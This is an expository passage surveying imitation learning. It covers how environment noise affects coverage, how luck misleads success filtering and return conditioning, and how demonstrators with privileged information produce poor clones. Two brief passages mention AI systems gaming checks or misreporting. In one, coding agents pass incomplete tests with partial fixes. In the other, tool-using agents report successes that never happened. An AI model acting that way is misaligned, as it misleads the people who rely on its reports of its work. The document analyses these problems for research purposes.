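1. In one dimension, the new state is close to a given recorded one with a probability of erf(0.5), which is 0.52.
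2. It is close in all seven dimensions with a probability of 0.52⁷, or about 1%.
3. With ten recorded next states, the chance that at least one of them is close enough is about 10%. With 200, it is 87.5%.

The proof treats the N comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same new state. If that state is unusual, it is probably far from every recording. Correcting for this hardly changes the result for ten recordings but lowers the result for 200 to about 66%. A robot with continuous joint angles also never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice N is the number of visits to similar states, which may be far smaller than the number of demonstrations.

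Belkhale and colleagues conclude that increasing N affects coverage much more than reducing σ does, but the comparison depends on the number of dimensions. If σ doubles in a one-dimensional task, restoring the old coverage takes slightly more than twice as many recordings. In the seven-dimensional example, doubling σ cuts the chance of coverage with 200 recordings from 87.5% to 2.4%, and restoring it would take about 84 times as many recordings.

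By this formula, noise can only reduce coverage. The formula leaves out the clone's own errors, which noisy recordings can help prepare it for. Belkhale and colleagues therefore add a looser definition, where a new state counts as covered if it is no further from the centre of the recorded next states than the furthest recorded one.

Suppose a clone's errors shift a one-dimensional state by about 0.1 per step, measured as a standard deviation. If the environment's own noise is 0.02, ten recorded next states typically reach about 0.04 from their centre, and the clone's next state falls within that range roughly 30% of the time. If the environment's noise is 0.1, the recorded states spread much more widely, and the clone's next state falls within their range roughly 80% of the time, even though the noise also disturbs the clone.

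### Noise in the environment and noise in the demonstrator

Belkhale and colleagues tested these ideas with scripted demonstrators. In one set of experiments, they added random disturbances to the environment, so the robot did not move exactly as commanded. In another, they added the disturbances to the demonstrator's choice of action. The tasks were to steer a point past an obstacle and to put the square nut from robomimic on its peg.

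The following table gives the clone's success on the nut task, averaged over three datasets, for different amounts of environment noise.

| Noise during recording | 200 demos, test noise 0.05 | 200 demos, test noise 0.2 | 200 demos, test noise 0.4 | 50 demos, test noise 0.05 | 50 demos, test noise 0.2 | 50 demos, test noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 27% | 7% | 40% | 17% | 2% |
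| 0.1 | 70% | 57% | 23% | 42% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 82% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 54% | 39% | 57% | 65% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 48% | 44% | 30% | 40% | 37% |

With 200 demonstrations recorded with little noise (top row), success fell from 56% to 7% as the test noise rose. Raising the recording noise to 0.2 improved success at every test noise level, including the lowest. Training on 50 demonstrations recorded at 0.2 also gave higher success in all three tests than training on 200 recorded at 0.05. Above 0.2, success mostly declined, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the recorded states had become too thinly spread. Some averages have standard errors of around ten points, so only the large differences in the table are reliable.

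Noise in the demonstrator's actions can spread the recorded states as widely as outside disturbances do, but it also makes the labels less accurate. When a gust pushes the robot left, the demonstrator steers right and the recording pairs the displaced state with a good action, whereas a trembling hand puts a wrong action in the recording. Trembles to either side average out given enough data. The mean of ten trembling actions is typically off by about 32% of the size of the tremble, and the mean of 1,000 by about 3%. Noise injection avoids the problem because it records the intended action as the label, not the noisy one that the robot carries out.

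The results of the point-steering task fit this explanation. Belkhale and colleagues chose the noise levels so that both kinds of noise spread the demonstrator's states equally. Averaged over all combinations of recording noise and test noise, clones trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded in 97% of attempts when the recordings contained environment noise and 93% when they contained demonstrator noise. With ten demonstrations, the figures were 96% and 84%. Adding environment noise to the ten recordings of a noisy demonstrator raised success to 97%.

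Results on the nut task were less consistent. In tests at a noise level of 0.2, clones of a demonstrator with strong noise in its actions did worse than clones trained with matching environment noise. They scored 73% against 82% with 200 demonstrations, and 49% against 70% with 50. When the recordings had half as much noise and the test noise was 0.05, clones of the noisy demonstrator did better, scoring 81% against 70% with 200 demonstrations and 61% against 42% with 50. Slight noise in the demonstrator's actions may therefore help more by adding states than it hurts by making the labels less accurate.

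A clone can still perform poorly when its demonstrations were recorded under the same noise it faces in use. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, studied a simulated arm that pushes a block to a target. A random action replaced the chosen one with probability p, and they collected a separate dataset of a million steps for each value of p. Cloning succeeded in 55% of attempts without noise, 49% at p = 0.05, 26% at p = 0.10 and 15% at p = 0.15.

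Part of this decline reflects a harder task, since an offline reinforcement-learning method also fell, from 73% to 42%. The data were also far from good demonstrations at any noise level, because they mixed an expert's trajectories with random ones from early in its training. The experiment therefore can't isolate how chance affects cloning when the demonstrators are competent, but it shows that plentiful data from matching conditions isn't enough if the recorded actions are poor.

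### Recent tests with added noise

Large pretrained robot policies are also sensitive to disturbances absent from their recordings. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π0, a policy that chooses robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. On LIBERO, the benchmark family that includes Libero-90, π0 normally succeeded in 96.0% of attempts. Uniform random noise in its actions reduced this to 63.5%, an external force to 37.1% and Gaussian noise to 31.4%. In a test of different noise levels, success fell to 52.4% with noise at 2.5% of the permitted maximum and to zero at 5%.

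Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy to withstand disturbances. With dead pixels in the camera image, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. It rose only from 63.5% to 69.8% with uniform action noise, and from 37.1% to 40.8% with an external force. The difference is probably due to coverage. A dead pixel does not change what the robot should do, so software can add dead pixels to recorded images and keep the recorded actions. A push moves the arm to a different state, where the right action may be different, and altering the images or actions in existing recordings does not reveal that action.

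More demonstrations helped somewhat. When a real arm had to pick up a bowl without disturbances, π0 always succeeded, whether it had learned from 25, 50 or 100 demonstrations. With disturbances, it succeeded 37.5%, 60% and 65% of the time, respectively. The fine-tuned version reached 92.5% with 25 demonstrations. The disturbances included changes in lighting and garbled spoken instructions as well as motor errors, so the improvement does not measure recovery from random movements alone.

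*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery directly by putting robots into awkward situations partway through a task and letting different policies continue from there. Adding random noise to a policy's movements during the first 150 steps produced 127 of the 200 LIBERO test cases. The others came from policies' own failures or from people who steered the robot off course. Six policies each completed at least 85% of the tasks from normal starting states, but the best of them completed only 64% from the awkward ones.

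The size of this gap is a poor guide to how often chance would cause a failure in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations that had led to failure and removed those that were nearly always easy to recover from. Comparing the policies is more informative. One policy succeeded in 98.8% of attempts from normal starts and 48.0% from the awkward states, while another managed 94.2% and 64.4%. An engineer who relied on the normal test would have picked the policy that was worse at recovering. Recovery was usually possible, since the average success rate is 91.8% when the most successful of the six policies is used for each case, though picking the best result afterwards inflates this figure somewhat.

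Simulated demonstrations often include fewer disturbances than real operation. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a controller demonstrated in simulation how to fly a small four-rotor drone past obstacles. On the real drone, a plain clone completed 3 of 12 runs, while a policy trained on demonstrations with deliberate disturbances completed 9. The plain clone repeatedly backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when a clear path opened in front of it.

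Agents based on language models face random events when they use other software. *PALADIN* (2025) lists calls that time out, malformed results and failures without an error message, and argues that training seldom exposes agents to them systematically. When a call fails, such an agent may get stuck or report a success that never happened. Even if each call has only a 2% chance of failing, 45% of tasks with 30 calls will include at least one failure. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reviews evidence that incomplete or wrong results from tools reduce the performance of a wide range of models, and that one bad result often leads to errors later in the task.

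Demonstrations for cloning should therefore include failed calls and what a competent agent did next. If a developer records the teacher only while every service is working, collecting more data will not add examples of how to respond to a timeout.

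## Luck mistaken for skill in filtered data

Recorded data often mix good attempts with bad ones, and engineers commonly handle this in two ways. *Success filtering* clones only the trajectories that ended well. A *return-conditioned policy* trains on all trajectories, with each trajectory's return as an extra input. When the policy is run, the engineer enters a high return, and the policy picks the actions that went with high returns in the recordings. The best-known return-conditioned policy is Decision Transformer (2021).

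Both methods assume that a trajectory with a good outcome shows how to get that outcome. This is true in a deterministic environment, where the same actions bring the same result. In a stochastic environment, a bad decision followed by good luck can end as well as a good decision. The outcome alone does not distinguish the two, so both methods treat every success as an optimal demonstration. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of results over actions with a high average.

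### The gambling task

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a single-decision task. The demonstrator takes each of three actions a third of the time. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A large gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1.

An engineer who wants a return of 1 keeps the trajectories that paid 1. Bayes' rule gives the share of them that took the small gamble:

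P(small gamble | paid 1) = (1/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 0) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The other two thirds took the safe action. A perfect clone of these trajectories therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) = −0.17.

Always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data would only make the estimate of one third more precise. The filter has removed every loss, so in the remaining data the small gamble always pays 1, as the safe action does, and no policy could produce such a dataset in the real task.

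Decision Transformer did about as badly in practice. With 100,000 recorded steps and the best choice of target return, it averaged −0.02.

### 2048 and Connect Four

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. Their simplified version gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The data came from a trained player and one that moved at random.

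In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that 20% of the time it failed to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a near-optimal player, which could force a win by moving first. The other half came from a player that always stacked pieces in the rightmost column and won only if the opponent failed to block.

The table compares Decision Transformer with ESPER, the repair that Paster and colleagues propose. The highest possible average is 1 in each task.

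| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The size of the gap in Connect Four is uncertain. Paster and colleagues report a score of 0.80 for Decision Transformer in their table, but write elsewhere that a return-conditioned agent could not exceed 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. The result for 2048 is clearer, and increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy there.

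### Conditioning on average outcomes

ESPER replaces the return of each trajectory with the average return of similar behaviour. It has three steps:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the player's actions, and penalises clusters that help a second network predict how the environment will respond.
2. The program estimates the average return of each cluster.
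3. A policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the cluster's average return.

In the gambling task, small gambles that win and small gambles that lose belong in the same cluster, because they differ only by chance. Both are then labelled −2.5, so when the engineer asks for a return of 1, only the safe action matches.

Assuming unlimited data and a policy that remembers the history, Paster and colleagues prove that the policy can reliably achieve a requested target if and only if knowing that a trajectory met the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The return does not meet this condition in the gambling task, since a gambler who finished with 1 must have been lucky. It does meet the condition in a deterministic environment, where ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

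In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, in which case ESPER's policy mixes them. Their method instead conditions the policy on a learned code for the future behaviour. The code must contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. When choosing actions, the method samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and gives the policy the best one. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery ice. When the demonstrator chose at random 70% of the time, Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

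Both repairs depend on learning which part of an outcome is due to chance. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail where a network can't learn a decent model of the environment.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a related method for robots in *π\*0.6*. They train a network on successful and failed attempts to predict how far a robot is from completing its task, and label an action as positive if the prediction improves by more than a set amount over the following steps. They then train the policy on all the data, with this label as an extra input, and set the label to positive when the policy is used. Because the prediction is an average over many attempts, luck late in an episode need not affect the labels of early actions, but luck within the few steps that a label covers can still affect that label.

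The robots more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items they completed per hour, but they also practised the tasks and received corrections from people, so the labels alone may not explain the gain. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) combines this method with success filtering. It trains its value model on both successes and failures, but trains its policy only on successful trajectories.

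### How close to deterministic the environment must be

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which a return-conditioned policy achieves its target. Let ε be the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the reward or next state differs from its usual value. Let α be the lowest probability, over all starting states, that a recorded episode reaches the target return. If the engineer subtracts each reward from the target as the policy collects it, then with unlimited data

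target return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

With ten decisions per episode, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only 1% of recorded episodes reach the target (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 points are available. The limit is looser for rare outcomes because a larger share of them may be due to luck. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and the policy is optimal if the target is the best possible return and some recorded episodes reach it.

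Lowering the target return solves the problem only in some cases. Suppose the better of two levers pays 1 with probability 90%, the worse pays 1 with probability 10%, and the demonstrator pulls the better lever only 10% of the time. Each lever then produces an average of 0.09 wins per episode (0.1 · 0.9 for the better lever and 0.9 · 0.1 for the worse), so a clone of the winning episodes pulls each lever half the time. No other target would work better, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1.

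The method can still need a lot of data when the task is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a task, in which the number of episodes needed to find a useful target grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens because the method uses the return of whole trajectories. If one operator does only the first half of a job well and another only the second half, no recorded trajectory is good throughout.

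Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, address this by resetting the target at every step to the best return in any recording from the current state onwards. In a random environment, though, that return may have been due to luck.

### Imitating success as a cautious improvement

A more favourable account comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. It concerns the gain over the demonstrator when each episode either succeeds or fails. For a given state, let π₀(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, Q(a) the probability of success after that action, and V the demonstrator's overall probability of success from that state. By Bayes' rule, a perfect clone of the successful trajectories takes action a with probability

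π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a) / V.

If the episode has only one decision, the clone's probability of success is the sum of π₀(a)Q(a)²/V over all actions. This equals V + Var(Q)/V, where Var(Q) is the variance of Q under the demonstrator's choices. As a fraction of V, the gain is

Var(Q) / V²,

which is never negative. In the gambling task, with a payment of 1 as success, Q is 1 for the safe action, 1/2 for the small gamble and 0 for the large one. V is 1/2 and the variance is 1/6, so the relative gain is 2/3, and the success rate rises from 50% to 83%.

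Russo proves that with many decisions the relative gain in every state is at least this large. The same number is the *χ² divergence*, which measures how far the clone's action probabilities move from the demonstrator's. It is the average of (π₊(a)/π₀(a) − 1)² over the demonstrator's choices. For the three actions in the gambling task, the ratios π₊/π₀ are 2, 1 and 0, so the average is again 2/3. Russo also shows that, to a first approximation, imitating success gives the largest improvement among all policies within a certain χ² divergence of the demonstrator. The variation in Q determines this limit, so the engineer does not have to set it.

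The method is therefore cautious, sometimes too cautious. If two levers succeed with probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5% and the demonstrator pulls them equally often, imitating only the successful pulls achieves 1% of the possible gain, raising the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a clone that reproduces π₊ exactly, and a demonstrator whose choices depend only on the state. If several operators with different habits supplied the data, the state has to include the history, which helps identify the operator whose behaviour the clone is continuing.

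### Whether the two accounts conflict

The theorems are consistent because they compare the clone with different policies. With the two levers that win 90% and 10% of the time, the demonstrator wins 18% of episodes, the clone 50% and the best policy 90%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues emphasise that the clone falls 40 points short of the best policy, while Russo's theorem concerns its 32-point improvement over the demonstrator. In the gambling task, the clone's return of −0.17 is well below the possible 1 but well above the demonstrator's average of −2.17.

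Fresh data can close the remaining gap in these examples. If the clone of the two-lever demonstrator plays new episodes and the engineer filters and clones them, its success rate rises from 50% to 82%. Another round raises it to 89%. The claim that more data can't help applies to recordings of one fixed demonstrator. Russo's theorem implies that an exact round never makes the policy worse, but he notes that progress could stall if the policy stops varying its actions. This procedure also requires running the clone.

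Imitating only successful episodes can make a policy worse if the success criterion differs from the real objective. Suppose a demonstrator takes a certain 10 points half the time and a 1% chance of 100 points the other half, a choice adapted from Yang and colleagues. The average return is 5.5 points. If the engineer keeps only the episodes that scored 100, the clone always gambles and averages 1 point. The rate of 100-point episodes doubles from 0.5% to 1%, as the theorem allows, but the average return falls by more than 80%.

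Russo describes a labelling rule that avoids this. The engineer scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and marks each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The certain 10 points then count as a success 10% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time. A clone trained on the successes gambles one time in eleven and averages 9.2 points.

A fixed threshold can still be the better choice. Russo simulates 100 levers, of which 99 have widely scattered payments averaging 0.5 and one reliably pays about 0.9. Cloning finds the reliable lever faster when only fairly high payments count as successes than when the random labels are used. If the threshold is very high, the other levers exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and the clone becomes worse than the demonstrator.

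Filtering can also narrow coverage. If an engineer keeps only the wet-grid episodes that finished in eight moves, she discards every episode in which a slip caused a delay, along with the operator's recovery. The clone will slip as often as the operator did but has no examples of what to do next. In Russo's terms, the clone can imitate the actions in successful trajectories but not the lucky draws from the environment. He proves that this mismatch between recorded and visited states disappears when transitions are deterministic.

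Failed trajectories contain information that filtering throws away. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) study a loss that imitates successes and also pushes the policy's probability of successful actions above that of failed ones. For single decisions, they prove that this loss does at least as well as imitating successes alone if both parts of the loss are strong enough. But they construct a task with several decisions in which imitating successes alone is better at every setting.

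### Success filtering in language-model training

Language model developers also use success filtering, which they call *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the procedure for mathematics, where a model writes several solutions to each problem and the developer keeps those with the correct final answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that answers questions about the physical world, had a similar training stage. An earlier version wrote four chains of reasoning per question, and the developers trained a fresh copy of the model on a selection of them.

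When a model only writes text, the environment is deterministic, so the only luck comes from the model's own sampling. A lucky choice of words is in the recording, and a clone can learn to repeat it. In this case, filtering makes the choices that led to success more frequent, in line with Russo's theorem. Sampling luck can have a large effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt but only 15.5% in all five of five attempts.

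A filter that keeps correct answers also keeps worthless reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. If a model guesses at random on questions with four options, at least one of four attempts is correct 68% of the time. To guard against lucky guesses, *Hy-Embodied* favoured questions on which the samples agreed, because four random guesses are all correct only 0.4% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence of skill if the model has a consistent bias.

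How often correct answers rest on bad reasoning depends on the task. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) examined flawed solutions to olympiad problems and found that most of the errors were guesses or logical fallacies. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but reached the correct answer, and found only two without a valid argument for it. In most of the others, the model repaired the error or the error did not affect the conclusion.

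For coding agents, the usual check is whether the program passes its tests. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLens* that training collections such as SWE-Gym commonly keep every run that passes. They scored 1,136 passing runs by how orderly the work was and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Of the 122 runs, 42 reached a solution by repeated trial and error, and 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests were incomplete.

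A model cloned from the partial fixes would learn to satisfy weak tests, so the problem there is a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective. The trial-and-error runs are less clearly a fault, since an agent allowed to retry until the tests pass can be slow but reliable. Another 15 runs used an unusual but valid approach. Sahoo and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the lucky runs, so the harm to a clone remains unmeasured.

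As in the gambling task, an agent's success can depend on luck when it relies on outside events, such as whether a web service responds. Suppose half the recorded agents check the result of a call and always succeed, while the other half skip the check and fail in the 2% of cases where the call goes wrong. After filtering, 49.5% of the remaining runs still skip the check, so a clone trained on them will skip it almost as often as the recorded agents did, even though every run in its data succeeded.

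A developer can look for such luck by repeating part of an episode. In *AgentClinic*, a simulated medical consultation, *Divergent Paths* (2026) restored conversations to the point just before the diagnosis and had the model give its diagnosis ten more times. The same conversation sometimes led to a different outcome, so even a perfect judge of the conversations up to that point could rank a successful one above a failed one only 89% to 95% of the time. A filter that kept the successes would select the doctor's earlier questions because of a diagnosis that those questions did not reliably produce.

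## Demonstrators that know what the learner cannot

A demonstrator that always chooses the best action can still be the wrong one to copy if its choices depend on facts the clone will not have. Researchers call such facts *privileged information*. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a person picking fruit who reaches for one that looks ripe but leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. A robot that copies this person but has no sense of touch will pick unripe fruit. It should instead turn doubtful fruit to look at it from all sides, but no recording shows this because the person never needed to do it.

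### The tiger and the treasure

The same paper reduces the problem to a choice between two doors, adapted from a classic puzzle in planning. There is a tiger behind one door and gold behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The player gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. Before opening a door, the player may listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1 point. In the simplest version, listening always reveals where the tiger is.

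The demonstrator already knows where the tiger is. It opens the safe door immediately and scores 10, the highest possible return. Over many episodes it opens each door about half the time. The clone doesn't receive the tiger's position, so the policy with the lowest cloning loss opens each door with a probability of one half. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is

½ · 10 + ½ · (−100) = −45.

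A player who listens first scores 10 − 1 = 9. More demonstrations would not help the clone, since none would include listening.

The usual checks on the data would not reveal the problem. Every demonstration is optimal and ends well, and the clone reproduces the frequency of each action exactly. Even recorded rewards would mislead an engineer, because every door opened in the data earned 10 points. The demonstrator's policy is not realizable for the learner, because it depends on the tiger's position, which the learner can't observe. DAgger doesn't help either, because when it queries the demonstrator at the start, the demonstrator names a door and never answers "listen".

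The missing behaviour can also be more complicated than a single action. Suppose each report from listening is correct only 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report would return −7.5 points on average. The best plan is to keep listening until one door has three more reports than the other, which returns about 5.2 points.

### Solvers that receive the future as input

Engineers can create the same problem when they use a solver as the demonstrator. A shop's sales records contain the demand for every past day, so a solver can quickly compute the perfect order for each of those days. But the shop's buyer has to order before knowing the demand.

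Gawas and colleagues classify solvers by how they treat uncertainty. A constructed example shows how much the choice of solver matters. A shop orders stock in the evening, and the next day's demand is 10, 20 or 60 units with equal probability. The shop loses 1 point for each unsold unit and 9 for each missed sale.

- A *myopic* solver considers only immediate costs. It orders nothing, because stock brings no benefit until tomorrow.
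- A *deterministic* solver replaces the unknown demand with a point forecast. With the mean as its forecast, it orders 30 units.
- A *full-information* solver receives the actual demand and orders exactly that amount.
- A *two-stage stochastic* solver looks for the single order with the lowest average cost over many scenarios. It orders 60 units. Each of the last 40 units has a two-thirds chance of wasting 1 point and a one-third chance of saving 9.

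| Solver | Order | Solver's average cost | Clone's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 270 | 270 |
| Deterministic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Full-information | 10, 20 or 60 | 0 | 111 |
| Two-stage stochastic | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The clone of the full-information solver has learned only that orders of 10, 20 and 60 are equally common, so it picks one at random. If it is trained to minimise squared error instead, it orders the mean, 30 units, at a cost of 100. The deterministic solver places the same order, because the mean of the perfect orders is the mean demand. Either way, copying the full-information solver, which never makes a mistake, costs more than three times as much as copying the solver that plans for several scenarios.

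Most of the damage comes from the unequal penalties. If a missed sale also carried a 1-point penalty, the average penalty would be 20 points for ordering 30 units and 16.7 for the best order.

A fifth type, the *multi-stage stochastic* solver, plans a whole series of decisions and accounts for information arriving gradually. It matches the learner's situation most closely but usually takes far too long to run. The two-stage solver simplifies the problem by assuming that everything becomes known right after the first decision, so it can overvalue waiting when waiting would reveal little.

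Gawas and colleagues tested three of these types on a simulated clinic with four physicians. About 25 urgent and 75 routine patients call for appointments, and the urgent ones tend to call late. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 points if the patient is urgent and 50 if routine, with smaller penalties for assigning patients to a physician they didn't ask for. Each clone learned from about 400,000 labelled decisions, and the table gives average results on 1,000 new instances.

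| Solver copied | Clone's cost | Urgent patients the clone turned away | Clone's cost with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 2,137 | 15.0% | 1,957 |
| Deterministic | 1,962 | 11.4% | 1,943 |
| Two-stage, 5 scenarios | 1,758 | 7.7% | 1,748 |
| Two-stage, 30 scenarios | 1,679 | 6.0% | 1,674 |

The full-information solver itself had a cost of 1,299, against 1,647 for a two-stage solver with 30 scenarios, so the better demonstrator produced the worse clone. On days when few urgent patients will call, the full-information solver can safely give the remaining slots to routine patients, but the clone lacks the information to identify those days.

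DAgger reduced the cost by 8.5% for the clone of the full-information solver and by less than 1% for the other clones. The first clone fills the schedule differently from the solver it copies, and DAgger provides labels for the situations that result. But those labels still depend on future calls, which the clone cannot see, so even with DAgger it did much worse than the clones of two-stage solvers.

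Better labels take longer to compute. Training took half an hour with the full-information solver and almost 24 hours with 30 scenarios. Training with five scenarios took under four hours and gave about four fifths of the improvement.

### Robots that see only images

Robotics engineers often deliberately use a privileged demonstrator. In a simulator, a program can read the exact position and speed of every joint, which makes the task easier to learn. The engineer trains a demonstrator with this information, then trains a second policy to copy it using only camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* studies when this works better than reinforcement learning directly from the images.

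In its mathematical model, an image identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. The learner receives the last L images and its recent actions, and the return of an episode is at most 1. If the environment is deterministic, the learner's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times δ, plus

2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. With 1,000 states, 100 decisions and δ = 1%, this expression guarantees nothing for three images but falls to about 0.02 for ten. A longer memory helps because a robot that has once identified its state can work out the later ones from its own actions. The theorem assumes unlimited data and concerns a relative of DAgger, not plain cloning.

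Random dynamics can remove this benefit. The paper constructs a task with a completely new random state at every step, so earlier images contain no information about the current one. With δ = 1%, the learner misreads the state at least once in 63% of 100-decision episodes, however many images it remembers. A learner that must match a different action in each state can't avoid these errors. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to match the demonstrator, and its guarantee in this model keeps improving with more images, although computing time grows exponentially with their number.

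The experiments used simulated walking robots, with three images as the standard input. Without added noise, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Plain cloning was competitive for a simple two-legged walker but not for a dog or a humanoid.

The researchers then added random noise to every motor command, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Providing more images did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning. These results match the theory, though the constructed task is far more random than a walking robot.

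Another experiment varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps. In longer episodes, the clone's loss as a share of the achievable return rose strongly, and DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the clone received all the information the demonstrator used. The comparison suggests that missing information, more than a shortage of recordings, makes errors accumulate over long episodes.

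The researchers set the robots' motor noise to 0.2 and compared demonstrators trained at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some demonstrators trained with more noise than the robots would face produced better clones than the one trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the robot's environment had no noise.

This is probably because noise in training favours smooth behaviour, with similar actions in similar states. For example, a demonstrator that knows its position to the millimetre can walk along the edge of a ditch and turn at the last moment, but a clone that misjudges the distance by a few centimetres falls in. A demonstrator trained with noise stays further from the edge and turns gradually, so the same misjudgement changes the clone's action only slightly.

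*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying a privileged demonstrator can fail even in a task with one decision, two states and two actions. Let γ measure how well observations distinguish the states, with γ = 1 if they identify the state exactly. The clone's shortfall can be arbitrarily close to (1 − γ)/4, or larger. At γ = 0.5, (1 − γ)/4 is an eighth of the maximum reward. This holds even with unlimited data, regardless of which policy collected it.

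They also give a condition under which the method works with a manageable amount of data and computation. The first observation must identify the starting state, and after that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. A robot on a wet grid meets this condition, however random its slips are, if it knows its starting cell and can sense the direction of every slip. The tiger task fails the first requirement because the first observation contains no information about the tiger.

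### Reading one's own actions as evidence

A clone with memory may be able to infer a hidden fact during an episode, but it can also make the wrong inference from its own behaviour. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when the road may be icy. The ice is invisible, and a self-driving car trained on recordings of these drivers doesn't receive the forecast. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence of a dry road because the drivers had heard the forecast. If the car applies the same rule to its own driving, it treats its high speed as evidence that there is no ice and keeps going fast.

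Statisticians call the forecast an *unobserved confounder*, a hidden cause of both the recorded actions and what happens next. Let θ stand for the hidden fact. A clone with memory that fits the demonstrations perfectly estimates θ as follows:

P(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) · π_dem(aₜ | sₜ, θ).

Here p(θ) is the probability of θ before the episode starts, and π_dem is the demonstrator's policy. The formula is correct for the demonstrator's histories. In the clone's own histories, the actions were chosen without knowledge of θ, so the last factor should be left out.

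A five-lever game, which the paper takes from Ortega and colleagues, shows how large the error can be. One lever pays out with probability 3/4, and each of the others with probability 1/4. The demonstrator knows which lever is good and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the clone starts by pulling a random lever, and it doesn't pay out.

1. Correct reasoning uses only the result. A failure is three times as likely with a bad lever, so the probability that this is the good one falls from 20% to 7.7%.
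2. The clone also counts its own pull as evidence. A demonstrator would be six times as likely to pull this lever if it were the good one.
3. The two factors combine to 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the odds of this lever against each of the others double. Its estimated probability rises from 20% to 33%.

The clone's estimate for a lever rises each time that lever fails, reaching 67% after three failures in a row.

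In experiments with episodes of 100 pulls, the behaviour of a cloned network with memory matched this calculation almost exactly. The network chose well when it continued the demonstrator's histories but did much worse than the demonstrator when it played by itself. Held-out loss does not reveal the mistake, because the past actions in held-out demonstrations are the demonstrator's and so are good evidence.

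The problem is worst when the demonstrator is consistent and the environment is noisy, because actions are then much stronger evidence than results. Consistent demonstrations are therefore a risk if the demonstrator has privileged information, although they are otherwise easier to copy. Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake. A model trained on the writing of knowledgeable people may guess a fact in one sentence and treat it as established in the next.

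### Remedies and what they require

The simplest remedy is to give the clone the missing information. For example, a self-driving car can download the weather forecast. Cloning can sometimes match the demonstrator's performance without the missing information, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) presents a graphical condition for when it can.

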